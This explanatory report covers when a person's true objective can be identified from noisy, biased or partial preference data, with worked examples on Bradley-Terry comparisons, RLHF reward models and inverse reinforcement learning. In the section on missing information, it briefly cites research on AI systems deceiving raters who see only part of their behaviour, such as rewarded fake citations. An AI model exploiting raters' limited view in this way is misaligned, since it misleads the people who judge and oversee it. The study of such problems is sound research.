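# When a true objective can be recovered from biased and partial preference signals

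## What does it mean to say that an objective can be recovered?

Preference inference is the problem of working out what a person wants from what they do or say. The evidence may be purchases, demonstrations of how to drive a car, star ratings, or answers to the question "which of these two replies is better?" Economists have studied the problem since the 1930s as revealed preference. Machine learning has two main versions of it. In inverse reinforcement learning, a program observes behaviour and infers the goal behind it. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of outputs, and developers train a reward model to predict which output people prefer. The developers then train an AI system to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. Language model developers use RLHF to shape how their models answer.

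All of this evidence is imperfect. People make mistakes, have habits and biases, and often judge things they have seen only in part. Whether an unlimited amount of such evidence would settle what a person wants is a question of identification, an idea older than machine learning. *The Identification Zoo* (Lewbel, 2018), a survey of the idea in economics, traces the textbook case to 1915, when Philip Wright examined an apparent demand curve for pig iron that sloped upward, as demand curves should not. He realised that it was a supply curve, traced out by shifts in demand. Each recorded sale reflected both buyers and sellers, and their effects could not be separated using the sales record alone. A person's choices mix two unknowns in a similar way.

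### The definition

Call what the person wants the *objective*, written as a function that gives a number to each outcome. Call whatever makes the observed signal differ from what the objective alone would produce the *distortion*. Together the two determine how probable each possible observation is:

$$(\text{objective},\ \text{distortion}) \longmapsto \text{distribution of data}$$

An analyst observes the distribution on the right-hand side and wants to recover the objective, the first entry on the left. The objective is *identified* if pairs with different objectives always lead to different distributions. Pairs that lead to the same distribution are *observationally equivalent*, and no amount of that kind of data can distinguish them.

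An objective can be recovered even if the distortion stays unknown. The usual statistical definition of identification requires the map from all the unknowns to the data to be one-to-one, which is stricter than necessary when only some of the unknowns matter. *A general theory of identification* (Basse and Bojinov, 2020) gives a definition that covers this case. Its example is a straight-line regression in which only the slope matters, not the variance of the noise. Each slope is compatible with infinitely many distributions, one for each variance, but the slope is still identified as long as no distribution is compatible with two slopes. The same definition applies to preference signals, with the objective in place of the slope and the distortion in place of the variance.

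Whether an objective is identified always depends on which objectives and distortions are assumed to be possible. Lewbel makes this point even about randomised experiments, where analysts routinely rule out certain measurement errors and dropouts before they begin. Allowing more kinds of distortion may make an identified objective unidentified, and ruling some out may do the reverse. Much of the disagreement about learning human preferences is about which distortions it is reasonable to rule out.

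### A 73% preference and three explanations

The standard way to turn comparisons into numbers is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. A rater (a person who compares or scores outputs) sees a prompt $x$ and two responses, $A$ and $B$. The model supposes a *reward function* $r$ that gives a number to each response to a prompt, and it sets

$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,A) - r(x,B)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

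Equivalently, the log-odds of preferring $A$ to $B$ equal the reward of $A$ minus the reward of $B$. A gap of 0 gives a 50% probability of preferring $A$, a gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 2 gives 88%.

Suppose that raters shown a long and a short answer to the same question prefer the longer one 73% of the time. The odds are 0.73 to 0.27, or about 2.7, so the log-odds are about 1. Suppose also that the log-odds are the sum of the difference in quality, which is what the raters care about, and a bias toward length, which sways them but isn't part of what they value. At least three explanations are consistent with the raters' 73% preference.

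| Quality gap (longer minus shorter) | Length bias | Log-odds | Preference for the longer answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 73% |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 73% |
| −1 | 2 | 1 | 73% |

The longer answer is better than the shorter one in the first row, equally good in the second, and worse in the third. To give the better answer, a system should write at length in the first row and briefly in the third.

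Collecting more comparisons would not show which row is correct, because every row predicts the same 73%. Going from 100 comparisons to 10,000 would only reduce the standard error on that figure from about 4.4 percentage points to about 0.4.

Shrinking the standard error is a problem of *estimation*, which concerns finite data, while choosing between the rows is a problem of *identification*. The economist Tjalling Koopmans, who coined the word "identifiability" in 1949, insisted on separating the two. In a passage quoted by Basse and Bojinov, he says that identification concerns the limits on inference "even from an infinite number of observations". Identification comes first, because no estimator can converge on a quantity that the full distribution does not determine.

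An identified quantity can still be very hard to estimate. *What can be estimated?* (2019) attributes this to the inverse map, from data back to the unknowns. Where that map is discontinuous, nearly identical distributions can come from unknowns that are far apart, so a tiny sampling error can produce a large error in the estimate. A more ordinary obstacle is the amount of data needed. For Bradley-Terry scores, *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) finds that this amount depends on how lopsided the preferences are and how well the compared pairs connect the items.

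An objective is *partially identified* when unlimited data narrow it to a set of candidates but not to a single one. Lewbel illustrates this with household budgets. If a survey measures only the share of their budget that people spend on food, and that share averages 30%, then the average share spent on clothing could be anywhere from 0 to 70%.

The 73% example can fall into any of these cases, depending on what one assumes about the length bias. If the bias could be any number, so could the quality gap, and the data don't constrain it. If the bias lies between 0 and 0.5, the gap lies between 0.5 and 1, so it is partially identified and we can tell which answer is better. If the bias lies between 0 and 2, the gap lies between −1 and 1, so either answer could be better. If the bias is exactly zero, the gap is 1. A developer who fits a plain Bradley-Terry model to such comparisons and reads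 the score as quality has assumed zero bias, perhaps without noticing, because the score includes anything that makes an answer more likely to be chosen.

### Which differences between objectives matter

Even with no bias anywhere, comparisons do not pin down the reward function exactly. Take any function $f$ of the prompt alone and define $r'(x,y) = r(x,y) + f(x)$. Then

$$r'(x,A) - r'(x,B) = r(x,A) + f(x) - r(x,B) - f(x) = r(x,A) - r(x,B).$$

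Under the Bradley-Terry model, adding the same constant to the reward of every response to a prompt does not change the probability that a rater prefers one response to another. The constant can differ between prompts, so one could add 5 to the reward of every answer to a medical question and subtract 40 from that of every response to a request for a poem without affecting any rater's choices. Preferences therefore identify only the differences in reward between responses to the same prompt, as *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2025) points out.

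For RLHF this gap in knowledge is usually harmless, because it does not change the best policy. A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation, here of each response to a prompt. The RLHF training problem rewards high scores and penalises drift from a starting model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, with $\beta$ as the strength of the penalty. Its best policy gives each response $y$ to a prompt $x$ the weight $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)$, then divides by the total weight of all responses to that prompt. Adding a function of the prompt, $f(x)$, to the reward multiplies all these weights by the same factor, $\exp(f(x)/\beta)$, which the division cancels. In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) treat rewards that differ by a function of the prompt as equivalent, and prove that they give the same preferences and the same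 best policy.

The same gap does matter when comparing scores across prompts. If a medical answer scores 3 and a poem scores 2, we can't tell from those scores which is the greater success. *ResponseRank* (2025) describes a related limit for whole domains. If raters compare code only with other code, their choices can't be used to put scores for code and scores for another domain on the same scale.

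Many tasks involve a sequence of actions rather than one reply. The reward function then gives a number to each state and action, and a *discount factor* $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 sets how much the future counts: a reward $t$ steps ahead counts $\gamma^t$ times as much as one now. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward ten steps away keeps about 35% of its weight. Write $Q^*(s,a)$ for the total discounted reward a person can expect after taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting as well as possible from then on. To infer the reward from what people do, one needs a *behavioural model*, an assumed rule that turns objectives into choices. A common one is *Boltzmann rationality*:

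$$P(a \mid s) = \frac{\exp\big(Q^*(s,a)/T\big)}{\sum_{a'}\exp\big(Q^*(s,a')/T\big)}.$$

The better an action is, the more likely the person is to choose it, so serious mistakes are rarer than small ones. The temperature $T$ sets how noisy the choices are. The person almost always takes the best action when $T$ is near zero and chooses almost at random when $T$ is very large. With two options and $T = 1$, the formula has the same form as the Bradley-Terry model.

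If $T$ is unknown, a second ambiguity appears. A gap of 2 at temperature 2 gives the same 73% preference probability as a gap of 1 at temperature 1, so the data determine values only up to scale. This ambiguity remains in the more flexible model in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026), where each response has a mean reward and a spread. Multiplying all the means and spreads by the same positive number changes no preference probability, and neither does adding a constant to all the means.

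So a claim that an objective is identified has to say up to what. From the most demanding standard to the least, the usual ones are:

- **The same numbers.** Comparisons alone never achieve this, because of the shift just described.
- **The same numbers up to shift and scale**, as with Celsius and Fahrenheit. Ratios of differences survive: if $A$ beats $B$ by twice as much as $B$ beats $C$ on one scale, it does so on the other.
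- **The same ranking of policies.** Any two courses of action come out in the same order.
- **The same best policy.** Only the top of the ranking has to agree.

The last two are easy to confuse. Suppose one reward function assigns three policies values of 10, 5 and 0, and another assigns them 10, 0 and 5. The first policy is best under both functions. But if that policy is unavailable, or training falls short of it, the better of the remaining two under the second function is the worst of the three under the first.

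Which standard is good enough depends on how the recovered objective will be used. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, make this precise by treating the data source as one function of the reward and the intended use as another. The ambiguity does not matter for that use if any two rewards that give the same data also give the same result. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2025) notes that this condition can be difficult to check outside simple cases, and proposes a robust approach that does not require every reward that fits the data to be equivalent.

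Adding a constant to the reward for every step can change the best policy without changing people's preferences. If a robot receives −1 for every step until it reaches an exit, its best policy is to leave quickly. If 2 is added to the reward for every step, the robot receives +1 for each step it stays, so its best policy is never to leave. When people compare ten-step clips of the robot's behaviour, the change adds 20 to the total for both clips, so their preferences stay the same. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) contains a proof of the general point for tasks of variable length.

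Scale can matter as well. In Lewbel's example, a study measures willingness to pay in dollars, so an estimate that is correct only "up to scale" doesn't give the amount the study was meant to find. Scale also matters when adding up welfare across people, because the total depends on how strongly each person feels. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) shows that populations with different total welfare can produce identical comparison data.

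### Noise, bias and missing information

Distortions come in at least three kinds, and they do different things to the map from objectives to data.

Random noise is inconsistency with no preferred direction. The same rater, shown the same pair on two days, may choose differently. Averaging over many choices corrects for it, but some noise is useful because it can reveal how strongly a rater prefers one answer. A perfectly consistent rater who prefers the longer answer picks it every time, whether they think it slightly or vastly better, so their choices reveal only an order. Under Boltzmann rationality with a known temperature, the *frequency* of choice reveals the size of the gap. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) states that, for comparisons of whole sequences of states, the full set of choice probabilities determines the total reward of every sequence up to one additive constant. *Models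 of human preference for learning reward functions* also proves that noiseless choices may not even determine the best policy. For example, someone who always picks $A$ over $B$ and $B$ over $C$ has not revealed whether a sure $B$ is better than a coin toss between $A$ and $C$. Noise is informative only if its form is known. If raters are less consistent on hard questions, a 60% preference on a hard question might reflect a larger gap than a 70% preference on an easy one.

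Systematic bias pushes choices in a consistent direction. The length bias in the 73% example does this, as would a tendency to favour whichever response appears on the left, a possibility that Kobalczyk and van der Schaar mention. Biases also affect choices over time. Skalse and Abate cite a large behavioural literature in which people discount the future hyperbolically, rather than by the constant factor $\gamma$ that most algorithms assume. Averaging preserves a bias that everyone shares, so even a million comparisons give a very precise estimate of quality plus bias, not of quality alone.

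A person who lacks information may judge without error and still mislead the analyst. A rater who wants accurate citations but cannot check them will reward a convincing fake as highly as a real one. The objective concerns what actually happened, but the rater chooses based on the value of what they *believe* happened. Adding raters with the same restricted view would produce the same choices. *When Your AIs Deceive You* studies this problem in RLHF, where people judge an AI system's behaviour after observing only part of it.

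The last two kinds are hard to tell apart in practice. Raters may favour long answers because length impresses them, or because they cannot verify the content and take length as a sign of care. Either reason could produce a length bias of 1, but giving raters time and sources might correct only the second.

### The true objective is itself an assumption

So far, this report has assumed that a stable objective lies behind the signals. Skalse and Abate state this premise openly, saying that there is a true reward function and that the data are a function of it. *UBP2* (2026), a paper on reinforcement learning from preferences, instead treats the "true reward" as an interpretation, a latent utility that generates the preferences. It claims to recover only some reward that would produce the same comparisons.

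Part of the assumption can be tested. If a rater's choices all follow the Bradley-Terry model with a single reward function, their log-odds must add up. Suppose $A$ beats $B$ 73% of the time and $B$ beats $C$ 73% of the time. Each pair then differs in reward by about 1, so $A$ and $C$ differ by about 2, and $A$ should beat $C$ 88% of the time. If $A$ actually beats $C$ only 60% of the time, no reward function fits the choices under this model. Pukdee and colleagues give the exact condition under which such a reward function exists for a set of comparison data.

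Passing the test does not prove that the score measures what people want. Pukdee and colleagues also show that a score always exists when the winning and losing responses come independently from two separate sources. A developer can arrange this by taking "winners" from a good text generator and "losers" from a bad one. The resulting data fit Bradley-Terry perfectly, even if nobody has compared the responses. The score is the logarithm of how many times more likely the good generator is to produce a response than the bad one. Data from human raters with a constant bias toward longer answers also pass. If each answer's score is its quality plus a bonus for length, the log-odds of preferring one answer to another equal the difference between their scores, although the score is not what the raters want.

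The test also doesn't show whether a person's preferences are stable. If they change with the wording of the question or the order of the options, each way of asking may produce its own internally consistent score, and we would need some further reason to call any of these scores the person's objective.

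## What does behaviour reveal if the person chooses rationally?

Even in the easiest case, where the person has one fixed reward function, the analyst knows exactly how the person turns it into choices, and the analyst can watch for as long as they like, many reward functions will still fit the observed behaviour. This ambiguity is often harmless if the analyst applies the recovered reward in the setting where they watched the person, but not if the setting changes. Analysts usually want the reward for use in a new setting, because if they only needed to reproduce what the person already does, they could copy the behaviour without recovering a reward.

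### A person who never makes mistakes

Suppose first that the person always takes one of the best available actions. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell formalised this problem in 2000, and their central theorem turns observed behaviour into a set of inequalities. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, restate it for a reward $R$ that depends only on the state. Let $P_a$ be the table of probabilities with which action $a$ leads from each state to every other, and let $P_\pi$ be the same table for the actions the person takes under their policy $\pi$. The policy is optimal exactly when, for every action $a$,

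$$(P_\pi - P_a)(I-\gamma P_\pi)^{-1}R \;\ge\; 0.$$

The term $(I-\gamma P_\pi)^{-1}R$ is the total discounted reward the person collects from each state if they keep acting as they do. So each inequality means that the person's own action must lead to states at least as valuable, by this measure, as those action $a$ would have led to.

If $R$ is zero everywhere, all the inequalities hold whatever the person does. Any constant reward makes every choice equally good, so it is consistent with any behaviour. Ng and Russell also noted that infinitely many other rewards may fit the same policy.

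Amin and Singh divide this ambiguity into two kinds. *Representational* unidentifiability covers the constant reward and rewards that differ only by a shift or a change of scale, which in their setting lead to the same behaviour in every environment. *Experimental* unidentifiability covers rewards that lead to the same behaviour in the environment the analyst observed but would lead to different behaviour in another.

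They illustrate the second kind with a maze. The person always takes a shortest path to a cell $x$. Perhaps only $x$ is rewarding, or perhaps a cell $y$ is also rewarding, but less so, and the person passes through it whenever a shortest path to $x$ allows. In the original maze, the route would be the same in both cases. If the analyst moves the walls, the person's new route can show that $y$ is worth something. Another arrangement, with $x$ at least 11 steps away and $y$ at most 4, can show that the person then prefers $y$, which gives some information about how much less $y$ is worth than $x$.

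The constant reward fits any route through any maze, so no arrangement of walls can rule it out. The analyst has to reject it on other grounds, for instance that a person with no preferences would have no reason to keep taking the shortest path.

### Why mistakes help

As with comparisons, the frequency of a person's mistakes reveals something about their cost. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, work out exactly how much this adds. Their person maximises discounted reward plus a bonus for acting unpredictably, with a weight $\lambda$ on the bonus. Write $f(s,a)$ for the reward of taking action $a$ in state $s$, $T(s'|s,a)$ for the probability that this leads to state $s'$, and $V(s)$ for the value of being in state $s$, bonus included. The person's choices then follow

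$$\pi(a|s)=\exp\!\left(\frac{Q(s,a)-V(s)}{\lambda}\right),\qquad Q(s,a)=f(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}T(s'|s,a)\,V(s').$$

This is nearly the Boltzmann rule, with $\lambda$ as the temperature, but a Boltzmann-rational person values the future as if they will act perfectly from the next step on, while this person accounts for the randomness in their own later choices.

To get the reward out, take logarithms and rearrange:

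$$f(s,a)=\lambda\log\pi(a|s)-\gamma\sum_{s'}T(s'|s,a)\,v(s')+v(s).$$

An analyst who watches long enough learns $\pi$ and $T$, and in this easiest case also knows $\lambda$ and $\gamma$. That leaves the value function, here written $v$, which nobody observes. Cao and colleagues prove that *any* $v$ will do. Pick one arbitrarily and define $f$ by the formula. Then $f(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}T(s'|s,a)v(s')$ equals $\lambda\log\pi(a|s)+v(s)$. In this model the value of a state is $\lambda$ times the logarithm of the sum of $\exp(Q(s,a)/\lambda)$ over actions, and that comes to

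$$\lambda\log\sum_a \pi(a|s)\,e^{v(s)/\lambda}=v(s),$$

because the probabilities add up to 1. So $v$ satisfies the equation that a value function has to satisfy. That equation has only one solution when $\gamma<1$, so the arbitrary $v$ really is the value function of a person with reward $f$, and that person really does follow $\pi$.

Counting equations and unknowns gives the same answer. With $n$ states and $k$ actions, there are $nk$ unknown rewards. The policy has $k-1$ independent probabilities in each state, so it provides $n(k-1)$ equations and leaves $n$ degrees of freedom, one for each state. In a grid of 100 cells with four moves, perfect knowledge of the person's behaviour gives 300 equations for 400 unknowns.

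Many rewards still fit the person's behaviour, though fewer than if they chose perfectly. If the reward were constant, the person would now take every action equally often, so we can rule out a constant reward if they take some actions more often than others.

Algorithms that return a single reward function must choose $v$ in some way. Cao and colleagues point out that a popular family of methods, based on maximum entropy, in effect takes $v$ to be constant. This amounts to assuming that the person does not look ahead.

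### Two rooms

A small example shows what the freedom to choose $v$ means. Each minute, a person picks which of two rooms to spend the next minute in, and always gets the room they pick. Let $\lambda=1$ and $\gamma=0.5$, and suppose the person picks each room half the time, whichever room they are in. Since $\log 0.5=-0.693$, the formula gives a reward for each move once we choose $v$ for rooms 1 and 2. Here are three choices of $v$, with the behaviour each would produce at two discount factors.

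| $v$ (room 1, room 2) | Room 1, stay | Room 1 to 2 | Room 2 to 1 | Room 2, stay | Picks room 1 at $\gamma=0.5$ | Picks room 1 at $\gamma=0.9$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | −0.693 | −0.693 | −0.693 | −0.693 | 50% | 50% |
| (1, 0) | −0.193 | 0.307 | −1.193 | −0.693 | 50% | 60% |
| (−1, 0) | −1.193 | −1.693 | −0.193 | −0.693 | 50% | 40% |

The person in the first row does not care where they are. The person in the second row values a minute in room 1 at 1 more than a minute in room 2, but loses 0.5 by picking room 1, whichever room they are in. At $\gamma=0.5$, being in room 1 next minute is worth $0.5\times1$ now, which exactly cancels the loss, so they pick each room half the time. The person in the third row has the opposite tastes, disliking room 1 but gaining 0.5 by picking it.

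No amount of observation at $\gamma=0.5$ can distinguish these three people, even though two of them want opposite things. If they could be placed in a room permanently, with no effort on their part, the second would choose room 1 and the third would choose room 2.

Suppose instead that the same people cared more about the future, with $\gamma=0.9$. For the second person, next minute's pleasure is now worth 0.9 and the penalty for picking room 1 is still 0.5, so the log-odds of picking it rise from 0 to 0.4, a probability of about 60%. If room 1 is worth $c$ more per minute and the penalty is $c/2$, the log-odds at $\gamma=0.9$ are $0.4c$, so the analyst can calculate $c$ from how often the person picks room 1. Only a constant added to every reward remains unknown, and in this setting it doesn't affect the person's choices.

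### Shaping and redistribution

The three rewards in the table differ by *potential shaping*, a change that Ng, Daishi Harada and Russell introduced in 1999. Give every state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential, and replace the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$ by

$$R'(s,a,s')=R(s,a,s')+\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s).$$

Suppose $\gamma=0.9$ and the person enters a state with potential 10. Shaping adds 9 to their reward on entry and subtracts 10 on the next step, which is worth 9 at the time of entry. These two amounts cancel wherever the person goes next, so over a whole lifetime the shaping terms add up to $-\Phi(s_0)$, where $s_0$ is the starting state. This total is the same for every course of action, so shaping doesn't change how they rank. In the two rooms, the second row is the first row shaped with a potential of −1 in room 1 and 0 in room 2.

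Behaviour also leaves the reward ambiguous when the reward can depend on where an action leads. Suppose a ferry lands at the north pier or the south pier with equal probability, and the ride is worth 2 on average. It could be worth 4 when it lands north and 0 when it lands south, or the other way round. Somebody deciding whether to board cares only about the average, so their decision doesn't reveal which is true. Skalse and Abate use the term *S′-redistribution* for any change to the reward that leaves its expected value the same for every state and action, including arbitrary changes to the reward for moves that never happen.

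They prove that the policy of a noisy but rational (Boltzmann-rational) person determines the reward up to potential shaping and S′-redistribution. The same is true of the person in Cao and colleagues' model. Two rewards that differ in any other way lead to different behaviour.

A perfect chooser's actions leave much more about the reward undetermined. Skalse and Abate show that this is true even if the analyst sees every action that ties for best. Each state can have any value, as long as the rewards make the best actions achieve exactly that value and all the others fall short of it, by any amount. The choices therefore reveal which actions are best, but not whether the others are slightly worse or disastrous.

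If the analyst stays in the same environment with the same discount factor, the ambiguity left by a noisy person's choices is harmless. Neither shaping nor S′-redistribution changes how any two policies compare, so every reward that fits the choices ranks all policies correctly. A perfect chooser's behaviour is guaranteed to reveal only the best policy. Skalse and Abate prove that, in every environment except the trivial one with a single state and two actions, such behaviour may not determine the full ranking, although particular behaviours can. A noisy demonstrator is therefore more useful to a developer whose system may fall short of the best policy, provided the noise has the assumed form.

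### Adding a second situation

Changing the discount factor separated the three people in the two rooms, and Cao and colleagues prove a general version of this result. If two people share a reward function but differ in their discount factor, their environment, or both, subtracting one person's formula for $f$ from the other's eliminates the unknown reward. This leaves $nk$ linear equations in the two value functions, which have $2n$ unknowns in total. If the two situations differ enough, the equations determine the value functions, and therefore the reward, up to a constant.

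"Differ enough" needs a test. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, supply one that a computer can check. Let $T^i_a$ be the table of transition probabilities for action $a$ in person $i$'s environment. The reward is identified up to a constant if and only if

$$\operatorname{rank}\begin{pmatrix} I-\gamma_1T^1_{a_1} & I-\gamma_2T^2_{a_1}\\ \vdots & \vdots\\ I-\gamma_1T^1_{a_k} & I-\gamma_2T^2_{a_k}\end{pmatrix}=2n-1.$$

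The rank is the number of independent facts the two policies supply about the $2n$ unknown values. The policies never determine the constant. A larger matrix of the same kind covers three or more people.

If only the discount factor differs, the condition is simpler. The person's actions have to make enough of a difference to where they end up. Formally, if each other action's transition table is subtracted from the first action's and the differences are stacked, the resulting matrix must have rank $n-1$. In the two-room example, picking room 1 and picking room 2 lead to different rooms with certainty, so the difference between their tables has the row $(1,-1)$ for each room. Its rank is 1, as required for $n=2$.

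Both groups tested their results in simulation. Cao and colleagues generated a random reward for 10 states and 5 actions and tried to recover it from the exact policy at $\gamma=0.95$. From six starting guesses, their program found rewards that reproduced the policy almost perfectly but were wrong. After they added the policy for $\gamma=0.25$, the same procedure recovered the true reward up to a constant, with errors about a tenth as large. Rolland and colleagues found that the rank condition held in all 100 random problems they checked, each with 18 states, and in a 100-cell grid where the two people's moves went wrong at different rates.

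Random problems usually satisfy this condition, but more realistic ones can violate it. Rolland and colleagues prove that the reward can never be identified, however many people are observed, if the state includes something that evolves independently of the person and of everything else in the state. The weather is an example, and people care about many other things they can't influence. Adding a bonus to the reward for every sunny day changes nobody's behaviour, because nobody can bring about a sunny day. Choices reveal how the weather changes the value of going for a walk, but not how much the person minds rain itself.

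One remedy is to restrict what the reward may depend on. Rolland and colleagues study a standard model of a firm that decides how much to invest while its productivity changes in ways it cannot control. The model has 400 states, so the condition requires a rank of 799, but the actual rank is 552. If the analyst already knows that the reward is a weighted sum of sales, remaining capital and investment, two firms' behaviour identifies the weights exactly. Another restriction is to let the reward depend on the state alone, and Cao and colleagues show that one person's behaviour can then be enough. In the two rooms, a state-only reward that produces 50/50 choices has to be the same in both rooms, which leaves only the first row. However, the analyst has excluded the other two rows by assumption, since all three fit the data equally well.

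A deadline can remove the need to observe a second person. If the reward stays the same over time and the analyst knows what the final outcome is worth, Cao and colleagues give conditions under which one person's changing behaviour identifies the reward up to a constant. For example, the person in the second row, with $\gamma=0.5$ and nothing to gain after the deadline, chooses 50/50 until the final move. On that move, room 1 offers no future pleasure to offset its penalty of 0.5, so they pick it just 38% of the time.

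An analyst who can design the environments needs very few of them. Amin and Singh give a procedure for a perfect chooser, where the analyst controls every transition. The analyst first runs a knockout tournament, pairing up the states and letting the person either stay or switch to the other state in the pair, which reveals the better of the two. Since all the pairs fit into one environment, the analyst can find the best of 1,024 states in 10 rounds and the worst in another 10. In the second stage, each remaining state offers a choice between staying there and a gamble between the best state and the worst. The analyst adjusts the odds until the person is indifferent, which gives that state's reward on a scale from 0 for the worst state to 1 for the best. Each round halves the uncertainty for every state simultaneously, so 7 more rounds bring it below 0.01, for a total of 27 environments.

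Amin and Singh themselves call this degree of control unrealistic, and also consider an experimenter who can only build walls in a maze. In one of their tests, each maze has 100 cells, with a reward of 10 in one cell, 1 in five others and 0 in the rest. They tried 100 mazes one at a time, with several settings of a standard method, and even the best result had an error above 5 in its worst cell.

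Outside a laboratory, the shared reward is probably the harder requirement to meet. The theorems need two people who want exactly the same thing and differ only in patience or circumstances, and the analyst has to know how patient each of them is. Rolland and colleagues suggest watching one person as their environment changes instead, but this assumes that the person knows about the change and adapts fully to it. Small errors in the estimated transition probabilities can also make a matrix appear to have the required rank when it does not, so Rolland and colleagues add a safety margin that grows with the size of those errors.

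### Taking the reward somewhere else

Economists have long wanted more than a description of behaviour, because behaviour can change when conditions do. Rolland and colleagues note that assessing a tax on financial trades requires knowing what investors want, since the tax may change the rule they trade by. The recovered reward therefore has to remain correct under new conditions.

Skalse and Abate prove that behaviour from a single environment is not enough to guarantee finding the best policy after the discount factor or transition probabilities change. If a behavioural model is unaffected by potential shaping, as all the standard ones are, then after any change in the discount factor, some rewards that explain the behaviour equally well have different best policies. The only exception is an environment where actions don't affect what happens next. The same holds for models unaffected by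 S′-redistribution when the transition probabilities change, even in only one state.

Skalse and Abate show that even a small change to the setting can cause a large error. They measure the distance between two rewards on a scale from 0 to 1, based on how much one could lose by optimising the wrong one. Whatever behaviour the analyst has seen, the rewards that fit it include pairs whose distance in the new setting is 1 or arbitrarily close to 1.

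The two rooms show why. At $\gamma=0.5$, a person whose taste for room 1 is $c$ and whose penalty for picking it is $c/2$ chooses each room half the time, whatever $c$ is. Moving to $\gamma=0.51$ changes the log-odds of picking room 1 by $0.01c$. If $c$ is 1, this is negligible. If $c$ is 1,000, the log-odds become 10 and the person picks room 1 almost every time, and if $c$ is −1,000, the person almost never does. Likewise, the ferry's average of 2 fits rewards of 1,002 for the north pier and −998 for the south, or the reverse. If the chance of landing north goes from 50% to 51%, the average rises to 22 in the first case and falls to −18 in the second.

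These cases depend on enormous rewards that happen to balance, which the theorems allow because they don't limit the size of rewards. An analyst who can justify a limit on the strength of the person's tastes can also limit the resulting error. In the two-room example, if $c$ is known to lie between −1 and 1, the log-odds at $\gamma=0.51$ change by at most 0.01. But the analyst can't infer the limit on tastes from the behaviour itself.

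This pessimism is compatible with the results on two people, which identify the reward up to a constant and so should allow any transfer, because those results make a different assumption about what the reward may depend on. Cao and colleagues assume that it depends on the state and the action, and that it stays the same when the transition probabilities change. If a passenger cares which pier they land at, the average reward for boarding changes with the odds, so two passengers facing different odds no longer share a reward in this sense. Varying only the discount factor avoids that problem, but it reveals only the average reward under the current odds. The usual solution is to make the outcome part of the state, so that being at the north pier has its own reward. This works if the analyst has listed all the outcomes the person cares about.

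Some transfers also don't require the reward to be fully identified. Rolland and colleagues find that every reward that fits two observed people produces the right behaviour in a third environment exactly when observing a third person there would not narrow the candidates further. They test this in a 400-state grid where random wind pushes the person one extra step. Because nobody controls the wind, the reward is never fully identified. But after they had observed four people, each under a different wind pattern, a fifth added no information, and the recovered reward gave the right policy under a wind pattern that none of the four had faced. The firm's behaviour carried over in the same way to a much more volatile economy. So transfer can succeed when the new environment differs in ways the analyst has already seen vary.

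### Asking for comparisons

An analyst can show a person two clips of behaviour and ask which is better, instead of watching what the person does. If the person judges a clip by adding up its rewards, comparisons of single steps reveal the difference in reward between any two state-action pairs. Shaping would change those differences, so it is no longer a problem. In the two rooms, one comparison between a minute in room 1 and a minute in room 2 would reveal the second person's tastes.

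A person may have more than one objective. In *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026) consider raters who care about several things, such as speed and safety, and can answer that two clips are incomparable. Their extension of the Bradley-Terry model makes this answer more likely the more the objectives disagree about the pair. With two objectives, a rich enough set of comparisons identifies their sum, but not which objective is which or how strongly they conflict. With three or more, the sum is still identified, but infinitely many sets of objectives give the same answers.

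Even with one objective, preferences leave a constant in the reward undetermined if raters judge clips by adding up rewards. For the robot at the exit, that constant decided whether it should leave or stay. In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, Knox and colleagues propose that raters instead judge by *regret*, which is how far the behaviour in a clip falls short of the best the robot could have done. They prove that unlimited comparisons of this kind identify a reward with the same best policies as the true one.

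The robot is one step from the exit, and $\gamma=0.9$. With a reward of −1 per step, leaving gives a total of −1. Waiting one step and then leaving gives $-1+0.9\times(-1)=-1.9$, so waiting has a regret of 0.9. Under the logistic rule, a rater who judges by regret has a 71% chance of preferring the clip in which the robot leaves. With a reward of +1 per step, staying for ever gives a total of 10 and leaving gives 1, so leaving has a regret of 9, and the rater almost always prefers the clip in which the robot stays. A rater who adds up the rewards in each clip is indifferent in both cases, because both clips total −1 in the first case and +1 in the second.

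The best action in a state always has a regret of zero, which fixes the constant that summed rewards leave undetermined. But regret is computed from the best possible future and is unaffected by potential shaping, so raters who judge by regret reveal the reward only up to shaping. In the two rooms, regret judgements could not distinguish the three people at $\gamma=0.5$. Regret is enough to identify the best policy in the same environment, while summed rewards transfer better to a new one if the missing constant does no harm there.

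It may not be possible to tell from a rater's answers how the rater judges clips. For any rater who judges by regret, there could be another who adds up rewards, and whose reward for each action is the negative of the first rater's regret. In the first robot case, the second rater would assign 0 to leaving and −0.9 to waiting, and would also prefer leaving 71% of the time. The two raters would favour each clip equally often in every pair, but they have different reward functions and different ways of turning them into answers.

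## Can the objective and the person's biases be learned together?

When the analyst knows how the person turns rewards into choices, systematic biases can be informative, just as noise can. In an example from *Human irrationality* (2021), two rewards lie near a hole. A rational person walks away from the hole whatever the rewards are worth, so the analyst can't tell which is larger. An optimistic person takes the risk and heads for the larger reward, revealing which it is.

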